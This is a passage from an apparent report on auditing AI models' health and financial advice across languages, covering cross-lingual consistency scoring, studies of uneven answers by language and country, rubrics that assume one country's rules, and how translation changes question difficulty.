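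If the same panel grades the clinicians and the assistant, a lenient panel raises both scores and affects the difference between them less. An auditor could repeat this in each language and compare the differences. But clinicians also vary between countries, so an assistant might beat overworked nurses in one country and only match specialists in another while giving equally good advice in both.

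Bilingual graders can make the marking more comparable. A doctor who reads English and Hindi can mark both sets of replies, which removes differences between graders, although the same person may still be stricter in one language. The IndQA experts all have native-level English as well as their own language, and they supplied an English translation of every question so that others could check it. Doctors who can grade both English and Hindi are easy to find, but few could grade both Hindi and Spanish, so an auditor would probably have to compare each with English.

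### Cost and the shortage of graders

Local tests need new expert work in every language. For the new question sets in *MultiFinBen*, three financial professionals spent 57 hours producing 152 questions with checked answers, or about 22 minutes per question. At that rate, 500 questions would take nearly 190 hours for each language, not including time to grade replies. Source material was also hard to find, and where a language had too little news, experts wrote news-style articles themselves.

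Non-expert grading is much cheaper. Hamna and colleagues paid 20 rupees per rating task. Their 810 questions and three models produced 2,430 replies, so rating each reply once would cost 48,600 rupees, or a little over $500, if each task covered one reply. Gumma and colleagues paid 15 rupees for about four minutes' work, but because of limited time and money, they still had only one native speaker grade each reply, on one of their four measures.

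Too few people can judge whether a dose is safe or a tax rule is current and also read the language well. The five Indian organisations had this kind of knowledge of their communities, but they worked unpaid and could spare only a few hours each. In a smaller language, the same two or three doctors might have to write the questions, draft the rubric and grade the replies, which would leave nobody else to catch their mistakes.

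## The case for comparing a system's answers with one another

A translated test needs reference answers, and a local test needs experts to write and grade it. For many languages and everyday questions, an auditor can get neither. But the auditor can still put the same request to an assistant in English and in Hindi and check whether the replies match, which doesn't require anyone to write an ideal answer. If the assistant tells only the English speaker which painkiller is safer, it has served the two speakers unequally.

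Supporters of this approach see it as a basic test of fairness, because people who ask for the same thing should get the same thing. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about financial advice in *Same Person, Different Advice*. They asked AI models how much of a US household's savings to put in shares, changing only one answer about the household's attitude to risk. They write that their test "needs no view on what the right advice is", because someone whose circumstances and preferences have not changed should not get very different advice. The same reasoning applies when only the language changes.

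Another argument is predictability. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) values consistency apart from accuracy, because people who build products on a model need to predict how it will behave. A hospital that has thoroughly checked its assistant in English, for example, would like some assurance that it behaves the same way in Hindi.

Two matching replies can both be wrong, and Bui and colleagues point out that researchers have assumed rather than proven that replies ought to match. An auditor can still use mismatches to decide where to send scarce experts first.

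### Translate, then evaluate

It is hard for software to compare a Hindi reply with an English one, because most tools for checking claims work best in English. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, get round this by translating the reply. Their method has five steps:

1. Ask the assistant a question in English, and ask it the same question in Hindi.
2. Translate the Hindi reply into English.
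3. Use a language model to split each reply into separate claims.
4. Count the share of claims in the Hindi reply that the English reply supports. This is the precision.
5. Count the share of claims in the English reply that the Hindi reply supports. This is the recall.

Suppose the question is whether to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The English reply makes five claims: the combination raises the risk of bleeding, the user should avoid it unless their doctor agrees, paracetamol is usually safer, black stools need urgent care, and so does bleeding that will not stop. The Hindi reply makes the first two of these claims and adds that taking ibuprofen with food can reduce stomach upset. The scores are:

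precision = 2/3 = 0.67

recall = 2/5 = 0.40

harmonic mean = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.50

Recall is there to catch short, vague replies. A Hindi reply that only told the user to avoid the combination unless their doctor agreed would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2. The ordinary average of the two is 0.6, which looks fairly good. The harmonic mean is 0.33, closer to the lower number.

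The score doesn't distinguish a useful addition from a dangerous error. In the example, the Hindi reply's reasonable remark about food lowers the score because the English reply doesn't mention it. If the Hindi reply had instead claimed that a single tablet is always harmless, the score would still be 0.50. Someone with medical knowledge therefore still has to read the claims that don't match.

The English reply also serves as the reference answer, although nobody has checked it. Gupta and colleagues chose English because most models perform best in it. This is a reasonable default, but the English reply to a particular question may not be the best one.

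### Results in 30 languages

Gupta and colleagues wrote 150 factual questions on eight academic subjects, such as college chemistry and African history, and asked 12 models to answer them in English and 30 other languages. In one case, a small Llama 3 model from Meta covered all three of Mendel's laws of inheritance in a 365-word English answer. Its Hindi answer, 85 words in translation, listed only two laws and explained them wrongly.

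These are the average scores of five of the models, where 1 would mean that the replies fully supported each other:

| Model | All 30 languages | Languages in Latin script | Languages in Indian scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.11 |

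Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence about today's assistants, but they show that the method can detect very large differences. Aya Expanse 8B, a small model, scored 0.56 in the languages its makers trained it on and 0.09 in the rest.

The same approach can compare tone. Gupta and colleagues took 100 Reddit posts from people seeking emotional support and checked whether a model's replies expressed warmth, showed understanding and asked about the person's feelings. Two replies counted as consistent if they did the same combination of these things. Aya Expanse 8B was slightly more consistent than Gemini 2.0 Flash on this measure (0.65 against 0.60) but far less consistent in its facts, so an auditor who cares about both tone and facts has to measure them separately.

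An auditor needs to know how high these scores can go before interpreting them. To test this, Gupta and colleagues translated English replies into another language and back, then compared the results with the originals. The content should have stayed the same, so a perfect measure would have given 1. The scores ranged from 0.86 for Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 for Russian and Spanish, with Hindi at 0.91.

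Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust. But the tools still measured differences of 6 to 14 points between texts that should have matched, and the errors were larger for some languages. The three languages in Indian scripts averaged about 4 points lower in this check than the three in Latin script. GPT-4o's gap between those groups in the main results was 11 points, so imperfect tools might explain about a third of it, but they can't explain Aya Expanse 8B's gap of 48 points.

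That estimate is rough, because the round trip translates each text twice, while the main test translates each reply once. On the other hand, software may be better at translating its own output back than at translating a model's original Hindi. Gupta and colleagues also had native speakers of ten languages rate short translated passages, which averaged 4.26 out of 5 for keeping the original information. At the rates they paid, 100 ratings cost about $8 per language, so cost is a weak reason to skip this check.

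More seriously, the study has no baseline for how much answers ordinarily vary within one language. An English–Hindi score of 0.68 would be only 0.07 below normal if two English replies to the same question typically score 0.75 against each other, but much more worrying if they typically score 0.95. An auditor can measure this baseline by asking every English question twice.

The method also needs good translation software. The translation model that Gupta and colleagues used covers 204 languages, and Google Translate covers 249, out of roughly 7,000 in the world. Both cover far more languages than any test written by experts, but they leave out many of the languages in which an assistant is likely to be worst.

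### Health answers, part by part

A single score for a whole reply doesn't show where two replies differ. Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for health questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese in *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* They used 426 questions, such as whether stopping denosumab, an osteoporosis drug, raises the risk of spinal fractures.

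GPT-4o split each reply into five parts and judged whether each part was consistent with the same part of the English reply, without translating the replies into English. The table shows how often GPT-4o found an inconsistency for two of the four models tested. Each range covers German, Turkish and Chinese.

| Part of the reply | GPT-4o | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer to the question | 23–29% | 27–38% |
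| Health benefits and outcomes | 31–46% | 54–63% |
| Guidelines and evidence | 38–49% | 65–73% |
| Caveats for individual patients | 60–69% | 78–86% |
| Advice to see a professional, and public health advice | 43–48% | 77–83% |

The direct answers agreed most often and the caveats least often. Warnings about who should not take a drug belong in the caveats, so a test that scored only the direct answers could rate two languages as nearly equal even when users of one were not given the warnings.

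However, replies counted as inconsistent didn't necessarily contradict each other. If one reply had no caveats, GPT-4o counted the caveats as inconsistent, and Turkish replies often left out caveats, evidence and professional advice. Schlicht and colleagues had planned to separate contradictions from partial overlap and irrelevant content, but they merged all three into one category because GPT-4o and the human checkers disagreed too often about which was which.

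Even with only two categories, GPT-4o's agreement with people varied by language. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.71 for Chinese, 0.66 for Turkish and 0.50 for German. Some of the differences between replies may also have come from how the questions were translated. Google Translate produced the Turkish and Chinese versions, and native speakers who checked 50 questions in each language found 98% of the Chinese translations satisfactory but only 84% of the Turkish.

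The method can also miss differences. When the researchers read a sample of replies themselves, they found that the English ones more often named specific studies and organisations, even in pairs that counted as consistent. Numbers, such as quantities or the year of a study, often differed between languages. The researchers could not say which reply was right, because they had no reference answers in Turkish or Chinese.

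In a small, more recent study, *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, the language-testing specialist Baluta (2026) put 12 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times each in six European languages. French replies were about 30% longer than German ones by word count, but this is weak evidence of fuller advice because German often joins into one word what French writes as several. More usefully, Baluta found that when users asked for emotional support, the institutions Claude referred them to depended on the language. Baluta was the only judge, so another reader might see the replies differently. A different referral may also be what a user needs, because a French helpline is of little use to someone in Romania.

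### The price of an hour's wait

Answers are easier to compare when the advice can be expressed as a number. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) told six models to act as a user's assistant. The user has arrived for an appointment and can get a partial refund by waiting another 60 minutes, and the model must accept or decline the offer for them.

The researchers tried 100 refunds between €0.10 and €1,000, repeating each offer five times. From the pattern of answers, they estimated the refund at which each model was equally likely to accept or decline. They then repeated the test in three other languages:

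| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

Changing the language from English raised the price in every case except GPT-4o and Claude in Chinese. Cedro and colleagues describe the largest increases as a hundredfold, but Llama's increase in Chinese was at least a thousandfold. The cost of living doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because the higher prices did not correspond to more expensive countries. There is no reference answer for the value of an hour of waiting, but it's hard to see why a Dutch speaker's hour should be worth over a hundred times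 as much as an English speaker's.

These models are old, and the smaller differences may have little to do with language. Cedro and colleagues also reworded the English prompt so that the user described the situation in the first person. That raised Gemini's price from €0.20 to €1.19, more than any of the three translations did. Translating a question always rewords it somewhat, so an auditor should try several wordings in each language. If prices vary as much between English wordings as between English and French, the problem is an unreliable model rather than unequal treatment of French speakers.

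A model might also use the language to guess where the user lives. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five newer models, but changed the user's country instead of the language. On average, the models accepted $12.20 for an hour's delay on behalf of users in Europe and $7.50 for users in Africa. He, Goethals and colleagues say there is no consensus on what would be fair, since wages and living costs differ.

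An audit of languages, though, should state the same country in every version of the question. If the French and English prices then converge, the model was probably guessing the user's location from the language. Location does not explain a difference that remains.

The auditor also needs to know how much a model's advice varies by chance. Bakshi and colleagues measured this for seven recent models by sending the same prompt twice. The recommended share of savings to hold in stocks differed between the two answers by an average of 0.6 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4.2 points for Mistral Large 4. An average difference of 4 points between English and Hindi would therefore be normal variation for Mistral but nearly seven times the normal variation for Gemini.

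Language can also change how a model behaves when it imitates people rather than advising them. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the age, sex, education and income of people in Nanjing who had taken a survey about gambling choices, and asked it to choose as they would. One gamble offered an even chance of 3.85 or 0.10. Based on the average risk attitudes the study estimated, the real participants would have swapped this gamble for a certain payment of about 1.82. GPT-4o's imitations would have taken about 1.51 when prompted in English and only 0.67 when prompted in Chinese.

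GPT-4o matched real Chinese participants less closely when it worked in Chinese. The effect was much smaller for Hong Kong participants, and o1-mini, another OpenAI model, showed little difference for Nanjing participants. These results don't measure advice to savers, but a model that becomes more cautious in one language might also recommend safer investments in it, so it is worth checking.

### Scoring advice by its consequences

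Suppose an assistant recommends holding 60% of savings in stocks when asked in English and 57% when asked in Hindi. Even a difference this small could add up over a working life. Choukhmane and colleagues, whose work on gender came up earlier, have a way to estimate how much. They simulate people who follow an AI's advice every year from age 22 until they die, at 90 at the latest.

One example is a simulated 26-year-old who earns $68,810 and has $24,380 saved. The program picks a request for advice that a real person in a similar position wrote, and replaces the age, income and savings with the simulated person's. It sends the request to GPT-5.2, which replies in ordinary prose. A second AI model turns the reply into amounts: $44,378 to spend this year, $5,400 to put into bonds and $12,445 to put into a broad stock fund.

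The program then draws a random year of pay changes, possible job loss and investment returns. The person's pay rises to $73,016 and their savings reach $43,310. The process starts again at age 27 with a new request. The researchers ran it for 1,000 simulated people.

When the simulation used only requests written by women, average wealth at age 60 was 4.1% (about $60,000) lower than when it used only requests written by men, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended holding less in stocks in response to the women's requests.

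The gender labels that the researchers added at random, such as "I am a woman", show how the gap in the recommended share of diversified stock funds divides between the users and the model:

1.50 points = 0.96 points from what people wrote + 0.54 points from the label

These figures describe advice in a single year, so they don't divide up the $60,000 difference at age 60.

More wealth at 60 doesn't always mean better advice, either. GPT-5.2's advice had people save so much that a standard economic model could explain it only by assuming they cared more about future spending than present spending. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the advice was to cut spending by a similar proportion even though they had savings they could have spent. An auditor could compare this drop in spending across languages as well as final wealth, because it shows how the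 advice would affect someone in a bad year.

Using this method to compare languages is only a proposal. The study tested advice for US adults and did not vary the language. An auditor in India could collect requests from people who use assistants in English and from people who use them in Hindi, then translate each request into the other language. Suppose the average recommended share of savings in stocks came out like this:

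| Who wrote the request | Asked in English | Asked in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| English users | 60% | 57% |
| Hindi users | 55% | 52% |

In practice, English users would get a recommendation of 60% and Hindi users 52%, a gap of 8 points. Five of those points come from differences in what the two groups wrote, and three from the language in which the model received it. The company could work on the three points directly. To reduce the other five, it might have the assistant ask more questions before giving advice, although some of that difference could reflect what each group wants.

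This would be harder than the gender experiment. Adding "I am a woman" leaves the rest of a request unchanged, but translation alters every word. The second AI model would also have to turn Hindi advice into amounts as accurately as it does English advice, or its mistakes would look like unequal treatment. The test would also have to be large, because answers to the same request vary. When Choukhmane and colleagues repeated a request five times, the recommended share in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, more than twice the language effect in this example. Most of that variation came from changes in the advice itself, since the conversion into amounts on its own gave a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

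The largest obstacle is that each country needs its own economic model. The existing model uses US wages, job losses, death rates, taxes, pensions and investment returns. A version for India would need Indian figures for all of these and would probably have to account for informal work and adult children who support their parents.

Even with both models built, a fair comparison would have to be between two languages within one country. If an auditor compared a Hindi speaker's simulated wealth in India with an English speaker's in the United States, much of the difference would come from the two economies. English and Spanish speakers in the United States would be the easiest to start with, since the existing model already covers the taxes and pensions that apply to both.

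## Whether the right answer is the same in every language

Suppose an assistant says bowel-cancer screening starts at 50 when asked in English, but at 45 when asked in Spanish. A supporter of translated tests would conclude that at least one answer is wrong, while a supporter of local tests might say both are right because the two users may live under different health authorities. The auditor has to decide between these views before scoring the answers, because the decision can determine whether they pass or fail.

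### Two views of correctness

Translated tests rest on the view that the right answer depends on the evidence, not the language. People who hold this view worry that "adaptation" might excuse bad advice. Bui and colleagues, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, describe a study by Xu and Hu in which two models gave more stigmatising judgements about mental illness when prompted in Chinese than in English, and underestimated how severe people's depression was. It would be hard to defend these responses as respect for Chinese culture.

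Still, the people who build translated tests seldom argue for this view. Bui and colleagues found that test builders usually translate because medical data in other languages is scarce. Two tests based on a Spanish licensing exam, for example, use the Spanish doctors' answers in every language, without input from doctors in other countries.

On the other view, good advice also depends on local guidelines, institutions and culture. Bui and colleagues use osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, to show how advice can differ between countries even when doctors everywhere read the same research. American guidelines combine a bone-density measurement with FRAX, a risk calculator that uses about 10 variables. Guidelines in German-speaking countries use a tool with bone density, age, gender and about 50 other variables. Both are used to identify patients whose fracture risk is high enough to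 treat, but a borderline patient could qualify under only one.

Some supporters of adaptation go further and want assistants to reflect traditional medicine. One study in the review criticises medical models for defaulting to Western treatments when roughly 80% of people in Africa rely on herbal medicine for primary care. This argument is weaker than the one from osteoporosis, because a remedy's popularity doesn't show that it works. An assistant should still have information about widely used remedies, including how they interact with other medicines.

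### A survey of 348 professionals

Bui and colleagues also asked professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States which view they held. They surveyed 170 medical professionals, 121 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops language software, and 57 anthropologists. Respondents chose between two statements:

1. The language of a question should not influence the answer, which should rest only on current scientific knowledge.
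2. Language is part of cultural identity, so the answer should refer to the medical practices of the culture to which the language belongs.

At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country chose the second statement. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany chose the first statement, compared with 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. An average of 61% of NLP researchers chose the first statement. Of the six medical and NLP groups, only the German medical professionals differed from an even split by more than chance would easily explain.

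This is some evidence that experts disagree, but it is weaker evidence about what doctors think. Of the 53 American medical respondents, 35 had no degree above a bachelor's, so most were probably not physicians. All three countries are also rich and Western.

The wording matters even more. A doctor who would give an American patient the same American advice in English or Spanish would reject the second statement, because it ties the advice to the language. But the first doesn't fit this doctor's view either, since American guidelines reflect more than scientific knowledge. Respondents could write in another answer, but the researchers assigned these answers to one of the two statements where they could and excluded the rest, which were under 5%.

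The optional comments suggest that the disagreement is smaller than the votes imply. Of 44 relevant comments, 13 mainly said that the medical content should stay the same while the explanation could vary. Another eight pointed out that language and culture are different things.

An auditor can't save time by replacing the experts with AI models. When 11 models played medical professionals from the three countries, they chose consistency about 84% of the time, while real professionals chose it 54% of the time.

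### Rubrics that assume a country

Dey, S and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond the Rubric* that a test containing one country's assumptions can underrate answers meant for people in another. They evaluated Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that a Mumbai charity built to answer questions about sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved community. They used HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. The chatbot answered 244 of the 330 questions they tried. An automated grader gave the answers consistently low scores, although local healthcare providers had rated several of them highly.

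One question was about the laws on breastfeeding in public. Myna Bolo said that India has no law against it and suggested a shawl for privacy, but lost marks for not mentioning that US law protects the practice. Another question was about the cost of having an IUD (a contraceptive coil) inserted. The chatbot said that government hospitals do it free and that the device costs about 150 to 300 rupees in a shop. The rubric called for an explanation of insurance cover and a price of up to $1,300 without insurance.

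Other examples are less convincing. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, Myna Bolo listed fish common in India, such as rohu and katla, while the rubric required a list of high-mercury fish to avoid. Dey and colleagues object that the rubric's list came from the American market. But mercury is harmful in any country, and the chatbot did not name any fish to avoid because of it. A better rubric would have listed the high-mercury fish sold in Mumbai.

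In another case, a woman who had given birth two weeks earlier said she was depressed and crying every day. Myna Bolo told her this was normal, suggested turmeric milk, chamomile tea and meditation, and advised seeing a doctor or therapist if the feelings didn't go away. Under the rubric, the reply should have given examples of prescription drugs. Dey and colleagues reasonably say that a chatbot shouldn't suggest these without a consultation. But Myna Bolo didn't ask whether she had thought of harming herself, which would be a serious omission in any country.

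Dey and colleagues don't report how many marks the chatbot lost because of American assumptions, and both people who reviewed the answers were co-authors. The whole test was in English, so the conflict was between countries rather than languages. American insurance advice would have been just as useless to an English speaker in Mumbai as to a Hindi speaker there.

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, measured the size of the problem in Japan. They used a language model to adapt 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics to Japanese healthcare, had physicians check the drafts, and compared the adapted rubrics with a plain machine translation. In 44 conversations the user's messages were the same in both versions, so they could grade identical replies from 18 models with both rubrics.

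The automated grader's verdict changed 17.7% of the time when the wording of a criterion had changed. Some of that was noise, because the verdict also changed on 7.3% of the criteria that were identical in both versions. The verdict changed 25.5% of the time for criteria that the drafting model had substantially rewritten for Japan.

One conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. All 54 replies failed that criterion. When the rubric instead required 119, the Japanese emergency number, 48 replies passed, and the other six advised emergency help without giving the number.

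The models' overall ranking changed little, so a hospital that only wanted to choose the best model could have used the translated rubrics. But an auditor comparing languages needs accurate scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 53.5% with the translated rubrics and 61.3% with the adapted ones, so a gap of several points between English and Japanese could come from using translated rubrics alone. Adapting the rubrics to Japan accounts for only part of the 7.8-point rise, because Hisada and colleagues also changed some of the users' messages and fixed faults in the original rubrics.

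### Language is a poor guide to country

A Spanish speaker may live in Texas or Madrid, but models tend to treat language as a clue to location. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese that named no country, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts.

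Without that instruction, the models more often compared several countries or kept to general principles. But the American-made models applied Chinese rules in 42.9% of their replies to Chinese prompts, compared with 0.4% for English ones. A Chinese speaker in California who asked about unemployment insurance could easily get an answer about the wrong country. Real users may give more clues about where they live than these prompts, so the rates could be lower in everyday use.

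The same thing happens to English speakers outside the United States. In 2026 Which? asked five chatbots 15 common money questions. It stated in most of them that the user was in the UK, but deliberately left this out of a question about travel insurance for existing medical conditions. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days. UK insurers generally ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years, so a UK traveller who relied on the reply might fail to declare an illness.

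*Can AI replace financial advice?* reports that Josh Wilson, who ran the test, found the answers much better when the question specified the UK. This was his impression from a small test. Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said it got different results when it tested ChatGPT with web search turned on.

A medical study separates language from country more clearly. For *Dr. LLM Will See You Now* (Zeng, Steinke and colleagues, 2025), researchers in four countries asked ChatGPT-4.5 about bowel-cancer screening and follow-up for the same 54 imaginary patients. Those in Italy and Romania asked in the local language as well as in English. These are the shares of answers that fully matched local guidelines or expert opinion:

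| Where the researcher was | Asked in English | Asked in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| United Kingdom | 55.6% | same as English |
| Canada | 50.0% | not reported |
| Romania | 40.7% | 40.7% |

In Romania, English questions did no better than Romanian ones, so the model's Romanian does not explain the gap of about 15 points between English in Britain and Romanian in Romania. ChatGPT may have been less accurate about Romanian practice, or the Romanian graders may have been stricter. Italy and Romania had no national guidelines covering every case, so two surgeons in each country judged the answers. The study used only 54 cases and an old model, so it is weak evidence that language makes no difference today, but it is another reason to compare languages within one country.

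Training data could also bias models' answers towards one country. In *Disparities in Multilingual LLM-Based Healthcare Q&A*, Schlicht, Sayin and colleagues (2025) asked three models questions based on health facts that appeared both in English Wikipedia and in its German, Turkish, Chinese or Italian edition. They then scored how closely each answer matched the passages in the two editions. Even when the questions weren't in English, all three models' answers matched the English passages more closely on average. Llama 3.3's answers to Turkish questions scored 30.9 out of 100 against the English passages and 27.4 against the Turkish ones.

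The comparison favoured English, however. The scoring tool works in English, so the researchers had to translate the non-English passages and answers first. Where several English passages covered a fact, they counted only the best match. The facts appeared in both Wikipedia editions, so the results don't show which country's advice a model would follow when the two conflict. An answer that matches Wikipedia can also be medically wrong.

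Schlicht and colleagues then tried giving the models a translated passage from the local edition along with the question. Llama's match with the Turkish passages rose from 17.3 to 78.7. The increase is unsurprising because the model could repeat what it had read, but a hospital could use the same method to supply its own country's guidelines. Searching for research papers by topic name and nationality worked less well and left the answers closer to the English passages than to the local ones.

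### Three kinds of question

Much of the dispute comes from treating all questions alike. An auditor can sort them into three kinds:

| Kind of question | Health example | Money example |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | Does taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raise the risk of bleeding? | What will a debt at 20% yearly interest grow to in three years if I pay nothing? |
| Jurisdiction-dependent | At what age does bowel-cancer screening start? | How much may I pay into a tax-free savings account this year? |
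| Dependent on the person's circumstances or values | Should I take a drug that protects my bones but upsets my stomach? | How much of my savings should I put in shares? |

*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, offers a simple test for jurisdiction-dependent questions. A question qualifies if its correct answer could differ between regions because local rules differ, even if the question names a country. To recognise the third kind, the auditor can ask whether two people in the same town, under the same rules, could both be right to make different choices.

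When the answer is the same everywhere, a translated test with one reference answer or rubric is enough. When the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the auditor needs a reference answer for each country and should use it for every language spoken there. *Location Not Found* (2026) shows one way to collect these reference answers. Its annotators answered translated questions for the countries associated with each language, and could mark a question as not applicable, such as "Who was the first president?" for a country that has never had a president.

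When the answer depends on the person, the auditor can check whether the assistant asks for the facts it needs. Which? asked the five chatbots it tested how much the user could borrow for a mortgage. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both salary and deposit, while Gemini and Google's AI Overviews initially asked only about salary. If an assistant asked English speakers for both and Hindi speakers only for their salary, it would be serving the two groups unequally, even though there is no single correct amount. Once the user has given the same facts and preferences in both languages, the advice should match.

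One conversation can contain more than one kind of question. Someone with severe chest pain needs an ambulance in any country, but the number to call varies. Sorting the individual criteria in a rubric is therefore better than sorting whole questions. Of the 1,022 criteria in the Japanese benchmark, Hisada and colleagues classified 335 as adapted to Japan's health system and 471 as unchanged or only reworded. These shares could be quite different for ordinary questions, because the researchers deliberately chose conversations that seemed to need varying amounts of adaptation.

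### What stating the country settles

When the right answer depends on where the user lives, adding "I live in India" to both the English and Hindi versions of a question removes much of the disagreement between supporters of consistency and supporters of adaptation. Both versions should then get the same answer, based on Indian rules.

The auditor can also check that the assistant takes the user's country into account. *MAPLE* (2026) pairs questions with a second place where the correct answer is different, to see whether the model changes its answer. An auditor could ask about tax-free savings in English and Hindi, first for a user in India and then for one in Britain. The answer should depend on the country but not on the language. If the question is about the bleeding risk of ibuprofen, all four answers should agree.

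Sometimes the country isn't specific enough. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that in an earlier test, from September 2025, six AI tools commonly failed to recognise that rules can differ within the UK, particularly on legal questions. It advises users to specify England and Wales, or Scotland. In the same test, ChatGPT said that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area. According to Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, the law requires it only for people travelling on a visa, so the answer depends on the traveller's visa status as well as on where they live.

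Naming the country in every question would also hide the failures that Wang and Suresh found, so the audit needs a second set of questions that leave the country out. Wang and Suresh recommend that an assistant either ask where the user lives or say which country's rules it is using, and the auditor can give credit for both. If the English and Hindi replies both state the British savings limit without asking where the user lives or saying that the limit is British, their agreement is a warning sign.

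Stating the country doesn't settle how an assistant should talk about sensitive subjects. In one HealthBench question, a woman asked whether to worry about a period almost two weeks late. Myna Bolo listed several possible causes and suggested thinking about a pregnancy test "if there's a chance". The rubric required it to recommend a test explicitly if she was sexually active. Dey and colleagues defend the gentler wording because sex before marriage is taboo in much of India. Some women might stop reading if the chatbot were blunt, but others might miss the hint.

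Supporters of consistency would want the same advice in English and Hindi, while supporters of adaptation might want gentler wording in Hindi. Bui and colleagues found no study that tested which approach leads to better outcomes for users.

### A study that could settle more

A randomised trial could answer this for the late-period question. Researchers would recruit women in Mumbai who ask a chatbot about a late period, some in English and some in Hindi. Within each language, they would randomly assign half the women to a reply that explicitly recommends a test and half to the gentler one, with the same medical facts in both. A week later, they would ask each woman whether she had taken a test, whether she had understood the advice, and whether she would use the chatbot again.

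If the explicit reply led more women to take a test than the gentler reply did in both English and Hindi, that would support using the same wording. If the explicit reply worked better in English and the gentler one worked better in Hindi, that would support adapting the wording to each language. A similar trial could compare replies that discuss traditional remedies with replies that don't, provided doctors had first checked that both were safe.

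Such a trial would need many participants. Suppose 70% of women take a test after one reply and 80% after the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference within one language, researchers would need about 290 women for each reply. To detect a 10-point difference between the effects in English and Hindi, they would need about 580 in each of the four groups, or 2,320 women in all.

The explicit reply could lead more women to take a test but also make more of them stop using the chatbot, which they may need later for something more urgent. The researchers would have to decide before the trial how much weight to give each outcome, preferably after asking the women who use the service.

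## Whether a translated question stays equally hard

Even after an auditor has settled the right answer for each country, translating a question can make it harder or easier. The auditor may then blame the assistant for a gap that the translation caused.

Exam boards have long had this problem with human candidates. Hambleton's *Adapting Achievement Tests into Multiple Languages for International Assessments* describes an international maths test in which one country's translators simplified the language by a whole school grade. Their pupils took an easier test, so comparing the countries' results became meaningless.

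*Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items* (Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci, 1999) compared the Hebrew and Russian versions of Israel's university entrance test. It found differential item functioning in 34% of the verbal questions, meaning they were harder in one language than in the other for candidates of equal ability. The rate was highest for analogies, at 65%. Most of the affected analogies favoured the Russian speakers, who took the translated version.

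### How translation changes a question

In the question about ibuprofen and a blood thinner, a Hindi translator could call the blood thinner "खून पतला करने की दवा", an everyday phrase meaning "medicine that thins the blood", or "स्कंदनरोधी", a formal term for an anticoagulant. Both are correct, but the formal term may be much rarer in a model's training data, and the model may then fail to connect it with warnings about ibuprofen. Chandra told Scientific American that key scientific words are very hard to translate because the Hindi or Chinese version of a term can be very different from the English one.

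A translated medical term can also make a question easier. "Which organ does nephritis affect?" tests whether a system knows the word "nephritis". A German translator might write *Nierenentzündung*, which literally means "kidney inflammation" and so contains the answer.

For a financial example, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, discuss a question from MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages. Mandy owes Benedict $100 at 2% monthly interest and pays after three months. How much does she owe? The English doesn't specify whether the interest compounds:

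simple interest: 100 + 3 × 2 = $106

compound interest: 100 × 1.02³ = $106.12

Every answer in MGSM is a whole number, so the reference answer has to be $106. Suppose a Hindi translator writes "साधारण ब्याज", meaning "simple interest". A system that gets the English version wrong by compounding the interest will get the Hindi version right. It will appear better at finance in Hindi because the translator removed an ambiguity. The two readings differ by only 12 cents here, but on a $1,000 debt at 20% a year, the total after three years is $1,600 with simple interest and $1,728 with compound interest.

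Some translations are wrong. Peter and colleagues found a German version of one problem that asked how many girls were in the Girl Scouts instead of how many were not. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives a French example in which the answer option "Wrong", a moral judgement, became "Faux", which means "false".

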